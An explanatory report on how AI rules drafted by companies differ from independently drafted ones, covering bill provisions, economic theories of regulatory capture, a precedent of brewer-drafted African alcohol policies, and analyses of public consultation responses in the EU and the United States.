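# How AI rules drafted by companies differ from independently drafted ones

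## Who writes AI rules, and which parts of a rule can differ

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, codes of practice and company policies that set out what the makers and users of AI systems must do. Legislators, companies that build AI, their trade associations and lobbyists, academics, trade unions and civil-rights groups all write them. These groups often write on the same question within months of each other, so readers can compare their wording directly. Much of the recent work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws usually identify by the amount of computation used to train them. Another large share concerns software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

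*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine texts on frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. California's first attempt at a frontier law, SB 1047, would have put duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed a much less demanding successor, SB 53, a year later. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. Congress has passed nothing comparable. CSIS observes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

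### Kinds of text, and whom they bind

A voluntary safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. When OpenAI (2026) issued a second document to match its practices to legal requirements, it described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Such promises have little legal force until a statute makes them enforceable, as SB 53 does. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, endorsed the bill, it pointed out that developers would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks.

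Policy blueprints are looser still. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a federal system, outlines its principles, and leaves the details to later talks among policymakers, industry and technical experts. The document is not binding, and a legislature could not enact it as written.

A model bill, by contrast, is ready-made legal text for legislators to copy, and it has no force until a legislature passes it. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), note that calling a bill a "model" does not mean it is good. Their three examples come from the human-resources software company Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, whose members include both state legislators and businesses. The union CWA offers its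 own in *Model legislation on AI in the workplace* (2026), and the policy writer Dean W. Ball has drafted a complete statute alone.

Companies and advocates also send legislators comments on rules that others are drafting. These comments may be formal letters or just slides, such as those Workday used to give its policy recommendations to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, quoted in the online discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, asked California to focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement".

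The last three kinds are stages that a single text can pass through. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026) reports that two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that sponsors release such a draft to draw out objections and do not intend it to become law in that form. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill developed from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. A bill creates no duties that a government can enforce until it is enacted, as SB 53 was.

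Some texts fall between these kinds. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its four duties for frontier developers are broadly worded, and the detail is in a Code of Practice that companies can choose whether to sign. Compliance with a binding law can also be superficial. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its practices.

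### The anatomy of a rule

Most AI rules, whoever writes them, contain some version of the provisions in the table below. The table's example clauses are invented. A "strict" wording requires more of the company or leaves it less choice, but it is not always the better law.

| Provision | Strict wording | Lax wording |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold, frontier models | "This Act applies to any model trained with more than 10^25 operations." | "This Act applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations by a developer with revenue above $500 million." |
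| Coverage, decision software | "This Act applies to software that is a factor in a hiring decision." | "This Act applies to software that is the controlling factor in a hiring decision." |
| Definition of harm | "Harm means the death or serious injury of any person." | "Harm means the death of more than 100 people in one incident." |
| Duties | "The developer shall reduce each risk to the level the agency sets." | "The developer shall publish its approach to risk." |
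| Outside checking | "An auditor whom the agency licenses shall test each model before release." | "The developer shall state whether it consulted an outside expert." |
| Power to stop a model | "The agency may suspend a model that poses a risk of catastrophe." | "The agency may suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe." |
| Penalties | "The fine is up to 5% of annual revenue." | "The fine is up to $10,000, if the breach continues 60 days after notice." |
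| Liability | "Any person whom a model injures may sue its developer." | "No person may sue a developer that followed its own framework." |
| Preemption | "States may enforce stricter laws." | "No state may enforce any law relating to AI models." |
| Power to update | "The agency may change any threshold by regulation." | "The agency may advise Congress to change a threshold." |

A coverage threshold determines who must follow a rule. SB 53 and the final version of the RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 training operations together with a $500 million revenue test. The EU AI Act's heaviest duties start at 10^25 operations. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen between the two thresholds. The lower threshold therefore covers about six times as many models, before any revenue test.

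Definitions of harm differ just as widely, but comparing them requires care because they can serve different purposes. California's SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk", which developers must plan for, to events on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The European rules count a single death as a "serious incident", which must be reported after it happens.

Requiring a risk to be "imminent" can delay government action. Suppose that tests in March show a model giving real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. The developer plans to release it in June, and nobody knows of a would-be attacker. An agency that may act on "a risk" can step in at once. If the risk must be "imminent", the developer can reply that no attack is about to happen, and the agency may have to wait until somebody is misusing the model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*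 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026 would allow a block only where the risk is both foreseeable and imminent. But the word doesn't show that a company drafted a rule. The FRONTIER Act, as summarised by the tracking site PolicyRisk, includes an emergency power over models that pose "imminent catastrophic risk". There is also an argument for limiting government power in this way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls in a way that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public, and even Bullock, who wants stronger federal powers, criticises the episode for giving the company no due process.

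The phrase "controlling factor" can decide whether a rule applies at all. Workday's model bill covers only tools whose makers designed, marketed or modified them to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision", according to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. If software ranks a thousand job applicants and a manager reads the top fifty files and picks one, the software has removed 950 people, yet the employer can say that the manager made the decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told The Record that the phrase "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday answered that the law should separate decisions an AI controls from those in which an informed person uses its output and stays accountable. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but Workday's text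 leaves the company to apply it by assessing its own system, with no independent audit.

Outside checking raises a similar question about who chooses and pays the checker. SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether they used one. Illinois's SB 315 makes an audit compulsory, but the developer hires and pays the auditor, and the law gives no agency explicit power to fill in the standards. Bullock expects auditors in that position to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He prefers the House discussion draft, under which a federal agency would license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest. So a duty that looks strict can weaken if the rest of the law gives no one the power to update it.

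The remaining provisions show the same dependence. A fine deters a company only if it is large relative to the company's revenue. A private right of action lets injured people sue under the law themselves, so enforcement doesn't depend on a busy public official. The Workday model does not include one. A safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, can undo that right. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, may cancel stricter existing duties, and its scope can depend on a phrase. The House draft would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock could not find that wording in any earlier preemption statute, so courts have no firm precedent for interpreting it.

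How a rule can be updated matters because training methods change faster than statutes. The European AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold. A passage dropped from California's SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general only send the legislature a proposal on smaller developers.

### From company-drafted to independent

A text is company-drafted if an AI company, its trade association or its lobbyists chose the words. It is company-backed if a legislator or official chose the words and a company publicly supports it. It is independently drafted if the people who wrote it have no financial stake in the companies it would regulate. These categories are points on a scale, and a bill can move from one to another.

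California's AB 2930 was a 2024 bill on automated decisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), calls it "author-sponsored", the author being Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. But her press release quoted a Workday executive who was "pleased to have contributed to its development", and the bill covered tools that were "a controlling factor" in a decision, nearly the same wording as Workday's "the controlling factor". Within months, legislators amended the bill and Workday moved from "endorse" to "support if amended", as Pluribus News reported in *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*.

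Legislators commonly consult companies on AI bills. Connecticut state senator James Maroney told The Record that he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him their model bill. Key language in his own bill matched the model nearly word for word. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff feedback on a Senate draft that the public had not seen. Legislators who don't consult companies may still adopt their practices. Anthropic said SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed, and parts of the House discussion draft then repeated SB 53 almost verbatim. In this way, an idea from a company's voluntary framework can reach a federal draft that no company wrote.

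Lawmakers borrow from advocates too. Pham and colleagues matched the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, almost sentence for sentence to the Lawyers' Committee's model bill. Groups that are independent of AI companies still have interests of their own; a union, for example, writes for its members. CSIS found that many of the same civil-society groups worked on both the European code and the American state bills, and that some shared philanthropic funders, so there may be fewer independent opinions than "independent" texts. Academics who take research funding from AI companies belong nearer the middle of the scale than those who take none.

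### From wording to motive

A lax clause doesn't reliably show what its author wants, for two reasons that apply to advocates as well as companies.

Selection can bias the comparison, because authors decide which texts to write and which to make public. Workday marked its model bill confidential, and the public knows of Anthropic's draft bill only because the news site Politico published it, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. A company's private drafts can differ from what it publishes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that preemption "should be surgical", but days after the leak, the company conceded that the preemption wording in its private draft was "not precise enough". When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as needed, but by Hashim's reading, the leaked draft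 would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. A comparison of published documents alone would have missed both contrasts. Leaked drafts are also a biased sample, since a draft that embarrasses its author is more likely to reach a reporter.

The other difficulty is that a lobbying text may be an opening bid, since people who expect to compromise ask for more than they hope to get. A company spokesperson first described the leaked draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), and within four days of publication Anthropic had promised to rewrite part of it. These events are equally consistent with a bid the company always meant to trade away, careless drafting, or a real preference that became too difficult to defend. Strict texts may also be bids. *RTFB*, a post on the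 blog thezvi, lists emergency powers and criminal liability among the provisions of a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and a drafter whose bill is unlikely to pass has little reason to moderate it.

Some differences between texts may come from the kind of document rather than from who drafted it. A blueprint may omit penalties to stay brief, whereas omitting them from a bill would be a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines what would make OpenAI's blueprint work, rather than why OpenAI wrote it. It concludes that the blueprint's obligations, which appear to be a list, form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Readers can judge a text's effect in this way without taking a view on its author's sincerity.

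Inferring a company's motive takes more than one document, because a single lax clause may be a bargaining position. That explanation is less convincing when the clause recurs across many companies' texts, or when a company keeps it after critics have attacked it and legislators have offered an alternative.

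## Theory: what a regulated company would be expected to write

To treat a clause as evidence of self-interest, one must first work out what a self-interested company would write. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly by considering oil refiners, truckers and chemical plants. Their theories give fairly definite predictions about the provisions of an AI rule, though some of them conflict.

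### Four theories of what an industry asks for

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation works mainly to the industry's advantage. Many economists had previously assumed that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Stigler's article is now the standard reference on regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. However, Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

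Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. He used the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, to explain why a powerful industry would want rules when it could ask for money. Refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining, so they preferred the quota. Industries also seek rules that hold back substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine.

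The closest AI equivalent of entry control is requiring a license to train or release a frontier model. A rule could also hold back a substitute, for instance by requiring every developer to monitor how people use its models. A company that runs its models on its own servers can do this, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often can't.

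Stigler expected politics to limit what large firms could get. Small firms have more influence over legislators than over prices, so they do better under regulation than their market share would suggest. Under the oil quota, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. By the same logic, a law that large AI developers helped to shape may still exempt small ones, so the $500 million revenue test in California's SB 53 doesn't show that large companies had no influence on the law.

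Later economists have softened the theory. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version by Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can benefit the public on balance but still hurt small competitors. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe more easily than small innovators can, and many small American banks closed under the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. An audit requirement for AI could likewise protect the public while also protecting the largest developers from smaller competitors.

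Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small rivals, which follow it. If a rule makes production dearer for the rivals, they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost, that is, if

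ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε′)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' cost of making one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. The dominant firm's market share is σ, and ε and ε′ measure how strongly buyers and rivals respond to a change in price. In an invented example where ΔMC is $6, σ is one half, ε is 1 and ε′ is 2, the bracket equals 2 and the price rises by $3. The dominant firm then gains if the rule adds less than $3 to its own average cost.

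The formula deals with costs that grow with output, as does most of the early theory, according to Hviid and Olczak in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. But much of the cost of complying with an AI rule is fixed. A safety audit of a model, for example, costs about the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Fixed costs work differently, by pushing some small firms out of the market and discouraging others from entering, an effect Salop and Scheffman also mention. A dominant firm pays least when it already meets the compulsory standard. On this theory, a leading AI company would be expected to propose detailed duties that match its current practice.

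Companies rarely argue for rules that benefit them by citing their own profits. They don't need to when another group supports the same rules on moral grounds, an alliance Bruce Yandle describes in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In his example, Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because the bars compete with their illegal liquor sales. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the late 1970s, he expected industry to welcome his efforts to cut costly rules, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. For AI, the theory predicts that companies will justify the clauses they draft by citing the gravest public dangers, and that safety advocates will want those clauses too. This is hard to test, because a rule that was simply a good idea would attract the same two groups of supporters.

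Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, consider companies that want to avoid a law. Citizens who want one must spend time and money organizing and lobbying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to these citizens and that getting it passed would cost them 4. If companies voluntarily provide 7 of the 10, a law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost. The companies thus avoid the law by doing less than it would have required. Their restraint can still be real. Using data on toxic chemicals, Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by the membership of conservation groups.

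*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a later set of experiments, found that fairly modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. If AI companies use voluntary programs to avoid strict rules, we would expect them to publish safety frameworks together when legislation looks likely, and to promise somewhat less than the bills under discussion would demand. If a law passes anyway, we would expect them to want its main requirement to be that each developer follow its own framework.

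### Strict duties or none

These theories can explain almost any text if one is free to choose among them. A company's support for licensing can be read as an attempt to raise its rivals' costs, and its opposition as an attempt to avoid regulation. A useful theory has to predict when a company will take each position.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, distinguish two kinds of capture. In entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler described, established firms obtain rules that keep others out. In corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or overridden. One of their examples is the preemption of state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking agencies ruled that those laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss suspect that firms find it easier to unite behind deregulation, which lowers costs for all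 of them, than behind entry barriers, which help some and harm others. If they are right, trade associations with members of many sizes are likely to ask for fewer duties, and any requests for stricter ones are likely to come from leading companies writing alone.

A single company may also want one clause to be strict and another to be lax. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why. Two developers face a law that requires a safety framework, tests before each release and an annual audit. Compliance costs each of them $20 million a year. Either could skip the tests and release its next model a month earlier, with a 25% chance that the government would find out.

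| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Annual compliance cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit from releasing a month early | $50 million | $1 million |
| Expected fine, if capped at $10 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected fine, if set at 5% of revenue | $250 million | $1.25 million |

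The duties hardly affect the large developer but could ruin the small one. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million would protect the small developer, but a company with $600 million in revenue would still pay 3.3% of it, over thirty times the share the large developer pays.

With the capped fine, the large developer gains $50 million by skipping the tests and expects to pay $2.5 million in fines. Better detection wouldn't change its decision, because even if it were certain to be caught, it would pay only $10 million. The capped fine does deter the small developer, which gains only $1 million from the extra month. A fine of 5% of revenue deters both. The large developer would then expect to profit from an early release only if it believed its chance of being caught was below 5%.

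The definition of a violation can matter as much as the cap. If the law treated each of twenty skipped tests as a separate violation, the expected capped fine would also reach $50 million and cancel the gain. Companies have other reasons to comply, such as the risk of losing customers after an accident.

A large developer with these incentives would readily accept the framework, the tests and the audit. It would resist penalties that grow with its revenue. It would resist a power to delay releases even more strongly, because a one-month delay costs it two and a half times its annual compliance bill. Company-drafted texts would therefore be expected to combine relatively strict documentation and testing duties with capped fines, limited liability and a narrow power to stop a model. A small developer would be expected to focus on the coverage threshold.

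### Other reasons for the same wording

A company might write exactly that text without meaning to serve itself, perhaps because its staff know more. Ball points out that many computing thresholds predate "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training, and would have missed some that were plainly at the frontier. An engineer at a developer is well placed to notice such an error in a bill. But honest technical corrections should sometimes make a rule more expensive for the company, and engineering knowledge is little help in deciding how large a fine should be or who may sue. If a company's amendments all lower its costs, or cluster in the penalty and liability clauses, expertise is a weak explanation for them.

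A company may also be motivated by fear of the government. Stigler called the state "a potential resource or threat to every industry", and a company may worry that officials will use a safety power to punish it for something else. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 makes that worry easy to understand. A company with this fear would be expected to ask for safeguards on how officials use their powers, such as written reasons, a quick hearing and an appeal to a judge. It has less reason to ask that a danger be larger or more immediate before anyone may act, although in practice a single clause often both adds a safeguard and raises that threshold.

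Companies also have to guess what a legislature will pass. *Bootleggers & Baptists (2018)*, a working paper that applies Yandle's theory to several presidential administrations, finds that the moral arguments that succeed can vary widely between administrations. A drafter who wants the strictest law that can pass in an unfriendly Congress may write the same words as one who wants a weak law. Their behavior should differ if a stricter version later gains enough votes, because the first drafter will support it and the second will look for reasons not to.

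Some people outside the companies sincerely hold similar views. Ball proposes that government authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers who choose to take part, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Critics would probably call that protection self-serving if a company had drafted it. Ball made the proposal as a fellow of three policy organizations, arguing that a central regulator would adapt too slowly.

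In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) relies on Stigler to argue for fewer AI laws. He thinks legislators who write rules for a particular technology will end up serving Google and Facebook, so they should mostly leave AI to the general law of contracts, fraud and injury. Developers could still be sued under that law, so a company that opposes these lawsuits as well as new AI statutes needs a further reason.

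### The biases of independent drafters

Independent drafters don't pay for compliance. An advocate who adds another reporting duty to a model bill may never learn what it costs. In Yandle's example from environmental law, regulators told petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a single target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money.

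Yandle at first blamed such rules on regulators' ignorance of economics. After talking to regulators, he decided that they were serving their own interests by trying to avoid making mistakes, enforcing complicated rules and annoying legislators. Simple, uniform rules help with all three. Legislative staff and agency lawyers who draft AI rules work under similar pressures, which gives them a reason to prefer one computing threshold for everybody, even where a more complicated test would fit the danger better.

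Advocacy groups and academics also need attention and funding. A bill that bans something or imposes criminal penalties is more likely to make the news than one that adjusts a reporting deadline, and donors who care about a particular danger tend to support people who write about it. This would push independent texts towards dramatic harms and severe remedies. The argument is as speculative as the one about companies and needs the same kind of evidence. Carpenter and Moss allow in principle that unions or activists may value some goods, such as safety, more than the public at large does, and could also pull regulation away from the public interest.

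The gap between a company's text and an independent one doesn't measure the company's bias. If a company proposes a fine of $1 million and an advocacy group proposes $1 billion, both may be far from the amount that would best protect the public, and that amount may not lie between them.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think scholars diagnose capture far too easily. They define it as a result or process in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry, and show that the industry sought this shift and that its actions plausibly caused a good part of it.

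Neither motive nor benefit alone meets this standard. An industry may gain from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also happens to suit the industry. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* adds that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can produce an industry-friendly policy.

Even a frank private document may be weaker evidence than it seems. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured the Commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested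 observer expected to happen. A leaked AI bill can likewise show what a company hoped for, but not that any legislature adopted it.

For AI rules, different parts of the standard call for different kinds of evidence. Two rival drafts show what each author would prefer, but they can't show a shift in policy, because neither is the law. Successive versions of one bill can show a shift, and dated lobbying letters can tie a particular change to a particular company. Intent is the hardest part to show, and interviews with people who worked on AI policy are more direct evidence of it than any statute. The account of the public interest has to come from a source other than the rival drafts, preferably one that predates the dispute. Otherwise the investigator takes the advocates' text as the public interest and counts every departure from it as capture.

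Few cases would meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss can offer no uncontroversial example. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that let no new trunk carrier into the market for decades, comes closest, but even there, there is little proof of intent. The definition is more useful for ranking evidence than for deciding whether capture occurred. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Weak capture reduces the benefit of a rule but leaves the public better off than with no rule at all. If company influence on an AI law amounts to weak capture, it is a reason to amend the law rather than repeal it.

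### A precedent: one alcohol policy for four countries

Researchers studying alcohol policy in Africa were able to compare an industry text with an independent standard. For *Alcohol policies out of context*, Bakke and Endal (2010) obtained draft national alcohol policies from Lesotho, Malawi, Uganda and Botswana through non-governmental organizations that had taken part in the consultations. According to its text, each draft was the product of broad consultation at two national symposia.

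The drafts were nearly identical. Bakke and Endal compared the Lesotho and Malawi versions electronically and found 108 changes in about 35 pages. Forty-seven replaced the country's name or other national details, 23 were small changes of wording, and 12 moved a passage elsewhere. Only the other 26 changed the substance. The properties of both files listed the author as "mramsay" and the company as SABMiller Africa Asia. That company was part of the multinational brewer SABMiller, whose policy manager for Africa was Mitch Ramsay.

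Bakke and Endal used as their independent standard ten measures recommended in research sponsored by the World Health Organization (WHO), including alcohol taxes, limits on opening hours and the number of outlets, and roadside sobriety checks. The drafts contained only a few of the ten. They put public education and personal responsibility first, supported self-regulation of marketing by the industry, and called for a review of drivers' blood-alcohol limits but did not propose random breath tests. They also reserved seats for the industry on a national council that would carry out the policy, monitor it and revise it every four or five years.

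Ramsay said that workshop participants had invited him to write up their proposals. Keith Evans, who ran the workshops with him, said that he had acted as an independent facilitator at the governments' request. But SABMiller had made Evans's participation possible, and he was listed as a consultant to a policy center that the large drinks companies fund. In the two drafts that list participants, about 40% came from the industry and fewer than 20% from non-governmental organizations. Ramsay's account might explain one document, but not how workshops in different countries arrived at the same sentences.

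The timing fits the theory of Maxwell and colleagues. In 2005, the WHO's member states asked for evidence-based strategies against alcohol harm, and Bakke and Endal think the industry probably wanted national policies in place before the WHO issued its advice. The Botswana draft resurfaced almost two years after it was written, when the country's new president proposed higher alcohol taxes.

The case is strong but incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Bakke and Endal had a measure of the public interest that was based on research and open to dispute, and clear evidence of industry action. Their evidence of a shift in policy was weaker. SABMiller said in its annual report that Lesotho adopted its policy in 2007, but there was no earlier government draft to compare it with. Bakke and Endal inferred intent, and they concede that their method reveals little about what happened inside the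 workshops. They also weren't disinterested, since both worked for FORUT, a Norwegian development organization active on alcohol policy, and they liken the brewers' role to letting Philip Morris design a country's tobacco policy.

Evidence from two other countries suggests that it matters who writes the first draft. In Uganda, parliament began the process and the Ministry of Health led it, with the industry joining later. The resulting draft differed more from the rest. Kenya's government developed its own policy with some industry involvement, and the result followed the independent research more closely. Policymakers had contact with companies in all these cases, so contact alone can't explain the difference.

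Bakke and Endal could cite evidence on which measures reduce drinking and injuries because governments had tried them for decades. Frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured which duties prevent a catastrophe, so a similar comparison of AI rules has to rely on argument instead.

Companies' influence may also become harder to trace. *Harmful Use of Alcohol*, a later review of the region, reports that the industry turned to subtler methods after the analysis appeared, including public relations, lobbying and charitable sponsorship. It also reports that Malawi's policy was delayed by more than seven years. *Corporate social responsibility, policy framing and strategic marketing* reports that Uganda approved a policy in 2019 that calls for strong regulation of production, availability, marketing and pricing. *Alcohol industry involvement in the delayed South Africa Draft Liquor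 Amendment Bill* used freedom-of-information requests to study the industry's part in the delay.

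## Counts over many documents: what companies and others ask for

Bakke and Endal had few enough alcohol policies to compare them line by line. Researchers with hundreds or thousands of texts usually sort them by type of author and count what each group raises, supports or leaves out. A preference that recurs across two hundred companies is very unlikely to result from careless drafting, although it could still be an opening negotiating position shared by the whole industry.

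### The European consultation of 2020

In 2020 the European Commission asked for comments on the White Paper that led to the EU AI Act and received 1,216 responses. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. Of the 505 left, companies and business associations sent 201, non-governmental organizations and consumer groups 109, and academic institutions 85. Trade unions, public authorities and others sent the remaining 110.

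The Commission's questionnaire had numerical answers, so Tallberg and colleagues could measure positions without interpreting prose. Respondents answered six questions about how much they worried that AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways that can't be explained, be inaccurate, or make it hard for injured people to get compensation. They answered six more about how important it was to have mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. Answers ran from 1, "not important at all", to 5, "very important". The researchers averaged each set of six into one score and used a statistical model to estimate the typical score for each group.

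| Respondents | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and less supportive of strict rules. They rated mandatory requirements about half a point lower than NGOs did, but still above the scale's midpoint of 3, so the typical business considered them important.

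If Carpenter and Moss are right, trade associations should ask for less regulation than leading companies do. In this consultation, however, individual firms and business associations gave similar answers about regulation. Technology businesses scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could easily be chance. So there was no sign that the 52 technology businesses wanted stricter rules than other businesses did, which they might want if they hoped to burden their rivals. The strength of a country's commercial AI sector mattered more. The model's predicted score for a business fell from 4.4 in a country with the weakest sector to 4.1 in one with the strongest.

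Respondents who gave scores this close to the top of the scale probably still disagreed about some things. One NGO might want a person to review every automated decision and another only the appeals, yet both would give human oversight a 5. Respondents' written comments show how much views can differ behind similar scores. The Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe warned that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault, would have "a chilling effect on innovation". A company could hold that view and still rate clear liability rules as important. PICUM, a Brussels NGO that works on behalf of undocumented migrants, wanted "a trusted external actor" to check compliance.

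### Ten thousand letters to the White House

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan, and in April it published the 10,068 comments it received. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely and used a language model to classify all 10,068. The 45 came from 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital organizations, six industry associations, three companies outside technology, and 11 universities, advocacy groups and think tanks.

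Industry and civil society disagreed most clearly about state law, audits and redress. Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted federal law to override state rules on AI, while civil-society groups tended to welcome experiments by the states. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights proposed legally enforceable bias audits. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination, and IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory third-party audits. A policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, wanted companies to document their data and algorithms so that people harmed by a decision could trace how it was made.

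Companies also disagreed with each other. Anthropic proposed requiring developers to test their models for critical national security risks if there was evidence of such risks, and it wanted export restrictions on some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Meta opposed export controls on open weights. The investors were the most hostile to regulation. True Ventures, for instance, called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups".

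The theory of fixed costs predicts that complaint from people who invest in small firms. But it also predicts that large companies will want to make their own practices compulsory, and most did not ask for this. IBM and Microsoft emphasized trust and documentation but wanted companies to be free to choose how to provide them. Anthropic came closest, with a proposal that would have burdened rivals who tested less but also bound Anthropic itself.

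The machine classification is harder to use. Carvão and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify each comment as Big Tech, Small Tech or civil society and assign it up to two of six "worldviews", such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate". After they removed 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, 16 counted as Big Tech, 249 as Small Tech and 9,318 as civil society. The civil society group included private individuals, every trade association and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. Because it grouped the U.S. Chamber of Commerce with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, its totals are a poor guide to what advocacy groups want. In an initial trial, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo matched Gemini on about 99% of the institution types but only about 85% of the worldviews.

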